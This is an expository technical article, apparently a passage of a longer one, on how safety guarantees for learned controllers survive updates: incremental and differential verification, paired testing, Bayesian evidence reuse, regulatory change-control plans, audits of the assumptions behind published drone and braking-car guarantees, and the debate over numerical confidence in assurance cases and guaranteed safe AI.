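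In the drone example, the tested contract covers the whole drone in poor satellite reception or strong wind. Any change to the drone's sensors, control program or motors invalidates all 1,738 test flights, so the engineer has to repeat the eight-hour simulation. That is about half the time plain testing would take for the same bound. The proof for the other 53% of scenes still holds if the updated drone meets the contracts the proof relies on.

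A change in the weather alone is easier to handle. Suppose the drone moves to a site where the proof covers only 20% of scenes. The 1,738 flights still show, at 99.9% confidence, a failure probability of at most 0.40% in the scenes outside the proof. If those scenes are otherwise like the old ones, the overall bound becomes

0.8 × 0.40% = 0.32%

### Reusing a proof about an old network

The braking car's proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. For smaller networks, such as a controller with a few inputs, an engineer may have proved something about the network itself, and retraining invalidates that proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that uses the old proof to speed up the new one.

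The networks are built from neurons that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. A prover first tries to bound the output for all inputs at once. If the bound is too loose, the prover picks a neuron, considers its positive and negative cases separately, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The splits form a tree.

IVAN removes the splits that helped little with the old network, then starts the new proof from the remaining tree. In a small example with four neurons, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations, while IVAN takes three. The prover still checks every case on the new network, so a poor starting tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

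The researchers tested IVAN on image classifiers after quantization, which stores a network's parameters with fewer digits so the network runs faster. The table shows how many times faster IVAN's proofs were than proofs from scratch.

| Network | 16-bit parameters | 8-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
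| Small photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Small photographs, wider network | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Small photographs, deeper network | 3.21 | 1.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the parameters more, so the old tree helps less. Ugare and colleagues report average speedups of 2.4 times for the classifiers and 3.8 times for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Hard proofs gained the most, with one falling from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while most easy ones barely changed. The experiments used rounding and random changes to the parameters, so they do not show how well the method works after retraining on new data.

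For a change to the last layer only, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is enough if the change is small. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, must be at most

(smallest proven margin) / (largest length of the vector entering the last layer)

when the requirement concerns a single output. For example, if the margin is 0.4 and the length is at most 20, the total change may be 0.02. Spread evenly over 50 parameters, that is less than 0.003 each.

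Another method proves a result for many networks in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each parameter with an interval and computes a reachable set that covers every network whose parameters stay within the intervals. An update that keeps the parameters within their intervals needs no new computation. But wider intervals give a larger reachable set, so the intervals must be narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

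Later work has done more to improve the search than to reduce the need for it. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that clearly outperforms IVAN when the updated network breaks the requirement, but only matches IVAN when the requirement still holds. The tool therefore helps engineers reject bad updates sooner, but doesn't make good ones easier to certify.

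Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save combinations of neuron states that a prover has found impossible and reuse them in later proofs, which makes proofs up to 1.9 times faster. The combinations remain valid only for the same network, so they can't be reused after retraining. The new question must also cover a subset of the old inputs and of the old forbidden outputs. The saved combinations would help an engineer who keeps the network and restricts the conditions in which the car may drive.

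None of these tools can carry over a guarantee about a camera, because nobody can specify the set of all images that show an obstacle at 11 m.

### Comparing two versions

An engineer can also bound the difference between the old and new networks. If the old camera network's readings are at most 1.6 m too high in 95% of approaches, and the new network's readings are never more than 0.3 m above the old one's, then the new readings are at most 1.9 m too high in those approaches, which is still within the 2 m tolerance.

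*Differential verification* proves limits of this kind for two networks over a precisely defined set of inputs. For camera images, the engineer has to measure the difference instead. This needs no laser, because the engineer compares the networks with each other, not with the true distance. If 299 new approaches contain no difference above 0.3 m, the engineer can claim, with 95% confidence, that such differences occur in less than 1% of approaches. The chance of a reading more than 1.9 m too high is then at most 5% + 1% = 6%. The images could come from ordinary driving, provided they resemble those from real approaches.

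A tester can compare two versions of a self-driving car by running both on the same simulated scenes with the same random noise. Suppose the old version fails in 50 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 40. If the versions were equally good and tested separately, the new one would have at least ten fewer failures about 15% of the time by chance. Using the same scenes lets the tester see which failures the versions share. Suppose both fail in 38 scenes, only the old version fails in 12, and only the new one fails in 2. If neither version were better, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur less than 1% of the time.

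This shows that the new version is better in the simulator, but it does not reduce the data needed for a safety claim. The new car's failure probability is at most the old car's plus the probability of a *regression*, a scene in which only the new car fails. Showing that regressions occur in less than 0.1% of scenes takes 2,995 pairs without one. If the new car never failed in those scenes, they would directly support a 0.1% bound on its failure probability. Pairing is more useful when the evidence for the old car comes from years on real roads, which a simulator can't reproduce. The tester can then add the simulated regression rate to the old car's failure rate on the road, if the simulator shows regressions as often as they would occur there.

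*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) compares two systems on many requirements at once. The systems *conform* if, for every requirement in a chosen family, their probabilities of meeting it differ by less than a limit c. For the braking car, the family could be "stops at least d metres from the obstacle", for every d. If the old car fails one of these requirements at most 1% of the time and c is 1%, a conforming new car fails it less than 2% of the time.

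Wang and colleagues compared how long a car took to settle in its lane under a conventional lane-keeping controller and under neural networks meant to replace it. The larger networks conformed to the conventional controller, but a small one might not. Simplified models of a Toyota engine system and a power grid did not conform to the full models, so a result from the simplified models may not apply to the full ones.

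The method adapts the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. A standard inequality for such tests requires 18,445 runs to determine one system's distribution to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the same number the Okamoto formula gives, and both systems need runs. Conformance is therefore useful for checking many ordinary requirements, but using it to show that a failure is rare takes many runs.

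### Using evidence from earlier versions

The tester's count leaves out tests of the old version of the car, although most updates change little. Bayesian statistics can account for the similarity by starting with a probability that the new version is as good as the old one, then revising it after each test.

Suppose that, based on its record, the old car fails in at most 0.1% of episodes, and the tester believes, with some probability, that the new car does too. The tester wants to be 95% sure that the new car fails in at most 1% of episodes. To be cautious, the tester assumes the worst case, in which the new car fails in exactly 0.1% of episodes if the belief is true and in just over 1% if it is false. Each clean episode multiplies the odds in favour of the belief by 0.999/0.99, the same ratio as in Wald's test.

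| Initial belief that the new car is as good as the old one | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

A plain count that ignores the old car needs 299 episodes, fewer than the cautious calculation needs with an initial belief of 50%. With an initial belief of 95%, the tester needs no new evidence, because the initial belief already contains the conclusion. Unlike a confidence level, the 95% in the conclusion describes how sure the tester should be about this particular car, given the initial belief.

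A high initial belief is hard to justify. If 29 earlier updates all left the car as safe as before, the maker could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such updates are harmless. But confirming that the 29 were harmless would take thousands of test episodes for each one. The next update must also be like the earlier ones, and replacing the camera network with a different design is not like adjusting its parameters.

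The method cannot support as strong a claim about the new car as about the old one. If the tester wants to show that the new car also fails in at most 0.1% of episodes, the cautious assumption is that a car over that limit exceeds it only slightly. Episodes without failures can barely distinguish such a car from one that meets the limit, so they hardly change the tester's belief about the new car.

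### Rules for changed systems

Some regulators let a manufacturer agree on the tests for a change before making it. Under US law, a medical device maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. For devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

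A similar plan for the braking car could let the maker retrain the camera network if the new version gives no reading more than 2 m too high in 299 fresh approaches. A change to the brakes or the braking threshold would need a new application. A whole-system plan could allow changes to any part if the updated car completes 299 fresh approaches without a collision.

Either plan would need a limit on the number of updates. A version that breaks the requirement in 1% of approaches has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the maker submitted ten such versions, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. To keep that chance below 5% over ten updates, the plan would have to require 528 approaches without a violation for each update.

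The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires road vehicle manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects any function that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension or a new approval. The regulation does not specify how many test runs are needed, so a manufacturer that retrains a camera network must itself justify the size of the new test.

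## What each safety claim assumes, and whether it says so

A manufacturer that justifies its own test must also justify the test's assumptions. Three published guarantees show how well researchers do this. Vin and colleagues counted 1,752 simulated drone flights without a failure. Geng and colleagues gave a 95% guarantee for the Mountain Car. ScenicProver presents an argument that its braking car keeps its distance in at least 91.55% of runs.

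In the table, *stated* means the researchers wrote the assumption down, and *checkable* means their data could show it to be false.

| Assumption | Drone count | Mountain Car | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes are independent draws from one source | Stated, checkable | Stated, checkable | Stated, checkable |
| New episodes come from the same source | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| The simulator matches the real system | Stated | No real system | Stated |
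| The test notices every failure | Stated | Not needed | Stated |
| The equations of motion are exact | Inside the simulator | Stated, checkable | Stated, checkable |
| A sensor reading is the true value plus an error | Inside the simulator | Stated | Inside the simulator |
| The tester knows the true state | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Episodes have a fixed or finite length | Stated | Stated | Stated |
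| The pieces of evidence are independent | Not needed | Not needed | Stated |
| Sensors or brakes meet their specifications | Not needed | Not needed | Stated, partly checkable |

### The drone's clean count

The drone count supports a success probability of at least 99.61%, with 99.9% confidence, if the flights are independent. If the program had simulated every scene twice with identical noise, only 876 of the 1,752 flights would be independent, and the bound would drop to 99.21%. Anyone with the code can check whether the program repeated flights this way.

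ScenicProver can derive its fixed number of runs from a time budget. The reported experiments all ended 4 to 10 seconds after the eight-hour mark, so they probably stopped when time ran out, not at a preset number of runs. Stopping this way is harmless when there are no failures, because an unsafe drone would still have to survive the same number of flights in a row. When there are failures, it could bias the bound if failed runs differ in length from successful ones.

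The wind speeds and the chance of poor satellite reception come from a scenario file, and the 99.61% holds only for the mix of conditions in that file. Vin and colleagues offer no evidence that any real site has the same mix. If 3% of real flights take place in snow, which the file leaves out, and the drone fails in half of them, the failure probability could be about 1.9%, or about five times the printed limit of 0.39%.

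The results are sound for the simulated system, according to a footnote that leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The gap is large here because the drone's camera-based position estimator processes no images. It takes the true position from the simulator and adds a random error, and the camera in the braking example does the same. Neither example tests a neural network for perception, so more simulated flights would not reveal how a real network goes wrong.

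The simulator also records the drone's position only once per time step. If the steps are 0.1 s apart, a drone approaching the wall at 2 m/s moves 20 cm between checks and could briefly come closer than the 1 m minimum distance without being recorded. The probability would then apply to a slightly weaker requirement, that the drone is at least 1 m from the wall at each recorded step.

The result covers a single simulated flight. For an inspection ten times as long, the upper bound on the failure probability rises to about 3.9%, and this holds only if each flight-length stretch begins under the same conditions as a sampled flight.

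### The Mountain Car's 95%

Geng and colleagues' theorem assumes that the equations of motion are known exactly. This holds in their study because the simulator uses the same equations as the proof. On a physical car, an engine 5% weaker than the equations specify would put the car about 0.014 units from its predicted position after 20 steps at full thrust, ignoring the effect of the slope. The reachable sets with seven regions are 0.048 units wide on average, so the car could leave them even if every camera error stayed within its limit, and the 95% guarantee would no longer apply. An engineer could detect the weak engine by comparing the recorded states with the equations, then add a disturbance to the proof, which would widen the sets.

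Writing the camera's reading as the true position plus an error assumes nothing by itself, since any reading can be written that way. But the engineer needs the true position to measure the error and to know which region's limit applies. A simulator provides it exactly. If a physical reference instrument is off by up to 1 cm, every limit must increase by 1 cm.

The controller needs the car's position and velocity, but the camera network estimates only the position. Geng and colleagues do not say where the velocity comes from. If it comes straight from the simulator, a real car would need another sensor with its own error limit, and the two sensors would have to share the 5% allowance.

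The theorem also assumes limits that hold in at least 95% of new runs. Conformal prediction guarantees that rate only on average over possible calibration batches, and Geng and colleagues do not mention this difference when they state the theorem. The theorem therefore has no confidence level that a regulator could compare with the drone's 99.9%.

The researchers state that the guarantee ends after 90 steps and that the car must start at rest between −0.55 and −0.45. Earlier work had verified the controller from −0.59, but they narrowed the range because the controller can be unstable outside it.

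Lindemann and colleagues describe conformal prediction as requiring no assumptions about the learned model or the underlying data distribution. This summary omits an assumption stated in their first result, that the old and new errors are independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable. That distribution can have any shape, but a change in it can invalidate the result. In their introduction, they name changes between training and deployment as a cause of unsafe behaviour.

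### The braking car's printed argument

ScenicProver prints the assumptions of its braking argument line by line:

- The car starts at rest, with more than a set distance to the car ahead.
- Both cars' speeds stay between 0 and 5.4, which is about 19 km/h if the unit is metres per second.
- Neither car loses more than 0.9 of speed in one step, which is also what full braking removes.
- The gap changes at each step by exactly the difference in the two cars' speeds.
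- The speedometer always shows exactly the true speed.
- Full braking always removes exactly 0.9 per step until the car stops, in at least 99% of runs.

The first four lines are assumptions of the contract for the whole car, and a run that breaks one satisfies the contract automatically. If the car ahead hits a barrier and stops dead, it breaks the third assumption, so the run counts as a success even if the braking car then hits that car.

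The printed argument does not report how often runs break these four assumptions. If 10% of them did, the bound on the probability that the car actually keeps its distance would be

91.55% − 10% = 81.55%

No physical speedometer is exact, so none meets the fifth line. The tool treats this contract as certain and doesn't lower the bound to account for it. A usable version would allow a small error, which would require redoing the proof. The last line does affect the bound, which would fall from 91.55% to 87.55% if full braking worked as specified in only 95% of runs.

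In the test of the perception system, the tool rejected 559 of 4,153 sampled runs and calculated the success rate from the other 3,594. Vin and colleagues do not explain the rejections. The result is valid for the remaining scenes if the rejections depend only on the starting scene, but if the tool rejects runs because of something that happens during them, it could be discarding failures. In the worst case, all 559 would have broken the distance limit, and the bound for the whole car would be about 78%.

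Vin and colleagues state that their pieces of evidence must be independent, but the total confidence barely changes without that assumption. The assumed sensor specifications matter more, because the version of the argument with the 94.59% bound treats them as certain in about a third of the scenes.

### Short lists and long ones

Counting failures of the whole system requires fewer assumptions than formal verification with component bounds. A physical trial requires fewer still because, for example, nobody has to write an equation for how a real car's brakes slow it. The tester still needs independent episodes, a way to notice every failure, and test conditions that match later use.

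For the drone, that last item includes every choice in the scenario file, and a reader who sees only "99.61%" does not know which of those choices matter. The component approach turns some of them into separate claims that specialists can check. For example, a brake engineer can see at once that 0.9 per step is too optimistic for a wet road.

Writing an assumption down does not test it, however. The braking argument openly assumes an exact speedometer, which no real car has, and the printed probability is not adjusted for this. Because Vin and colleagues test the perception system in simulation, the component argument also depends on the simulator and the scenario file, in addition to its extra assumptions.

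### Should a safety argument carry a number?

ScenicProver's printed argument is an example of an *assurance case*, a structured argument that supports a claim about a system with smaller claims and, at the bottom, evidence. Engineers also call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the approach to a British review of workplace safety in the 1970s, which found that detailed rules encouraged unthinking compliance and quickly went out of date. Regulators now use safety cases for oil platforms, railways and some medical devices.

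Rushby, Xu and colleagues (2015) argue in a NASA report that an assurance case cannot prove its claim unequivocally, so much of the report covers how to interpret less-than-definitive arguments and counteract confirmation bias. In a workshop paper from the same year, *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015), Rushby proposes judging evidence and reasoning separately. Assessors first decide whether each piece of evidence is credible enough to accept as a premise, then use logic to check the steps from the premises to the conclusion.

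Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined twelve proposed methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks (diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities), six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then looked for a similar case in which the method gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine of the twelve.

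One of the Bayesian proposals rates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in the specification and in the proof. With equal weights, very low confidence in the specification and very high confidence in the proof average to medium confidence. But even a perfect proof doesn't show that the computation is correct if the specification is wrong.

Graydon and Holloway also criticised the evidence proposers gave for their methods. Most had offered a single worked example with a plausible result, which cannot show that a method is reliable. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such figures to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

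Rushby (2017) agreed with much of this in a talk, although he described all twelve methods as giving implausible results. He said this was because they treat an assurance case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. His and Robin Bloomfield's approach, Assurance 2.0, instead requires assessors to find the argument logically sound before they calculate anything. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), distinguishes a claim that contains a number, such as a reliability figure, from confidence in a claim that does not.

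The drone's guarantee needs both kinds of number, because neither the 99.61% nor the 99.9% describes how sure an assessor should be that the simulated sensors are at least as bad as real ones. If the assessor is 90% sure, the doubt that a real drone meets the 99.61% is up to

10% + 0.1% = 10.1%

More simulation could reduce only the 0.1%.

This calculation uses the *sum of doubts*, a rule that Bloomfield and Rushby presented in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). ScenicProver uses the same arithmetic to combine contracts. In their latest report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the rule for general use. It gives an argument with 20 pieces of evidence, each 95% certain, a confidence of zero, however good the reasoning.

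The rule also understates confidence when an engineer checks the same thing twice. Suppose testing and code analysis each remove 90% of the concerns about a program, and the concerns they miss are unrelated. Together they remove 99%, but adding the two remaining 10% doubts gives a figure of only 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method therefore uses different formulas depending on whether smaller claims back each other up, cover separate circumstances, or relate in some other way. ScenicProver's sum is still appropriate when every part has to work, since it then gives the worst case.

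Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That does not meet the demand for experiments or historical studies, because a method can avoid known errors and still mislead assessors in ways nobody has looked for. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that the inputs are judgments.

They give one historical example that supports using numbers and one that shows the danger of trusting them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

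The two sides are closer than their papers suggest. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides by the Assurance 2.0 team, rules out using probabilistic doubt for overall decisions. Probabilistic doubt is meant to help assessors find weak parts of an argument and compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance. Graydon and Holloway object mainly to using such figures to approve a system.

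*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0's calculation as reasonable when assessors need only a rough estimate, and presents software that performs it using the sum of doubts. Ten months later, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of the sum of doubts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of the component approach for AI systems in general. In this version, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In the Mountain Car study, the equations of motion and the camera's error limits are the world model, and the program that computes reachable sets is the verifier.

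The proposal ranks world models by how explicit they are. The lowest level has no world model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI's training data. Near the top are models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. The argument for an explicit model is that other people can inspect it and find mistakes, such as the assumption that the braking car's speedometer is perfect.

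Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model is not a proof about the physical world. He argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. He thought proofs could at best cover rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods. Seshia, a co-author of the proposal, and two colleagues had raised a similar difficulty in 2016 when discussing rush-hour traffic.

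One response is to weaken the guarantee, as in ScenicProver, which Seshia also co-wrote. It requires only a simulator of the environment, not a full mathematical world model, and it gives a probability for one set of scenarios rather than a proof for every environment. This avoids having to write equations for traffic, but it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because the simulator can also be wrong.

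The proofs that an AI tool wrote for the drone still assume that the drone responds to commands as specified in a crosswind. Vin and colleagues suggest wind-tunnel tests to establish that, and writing proofs faster does not shorten those tests.
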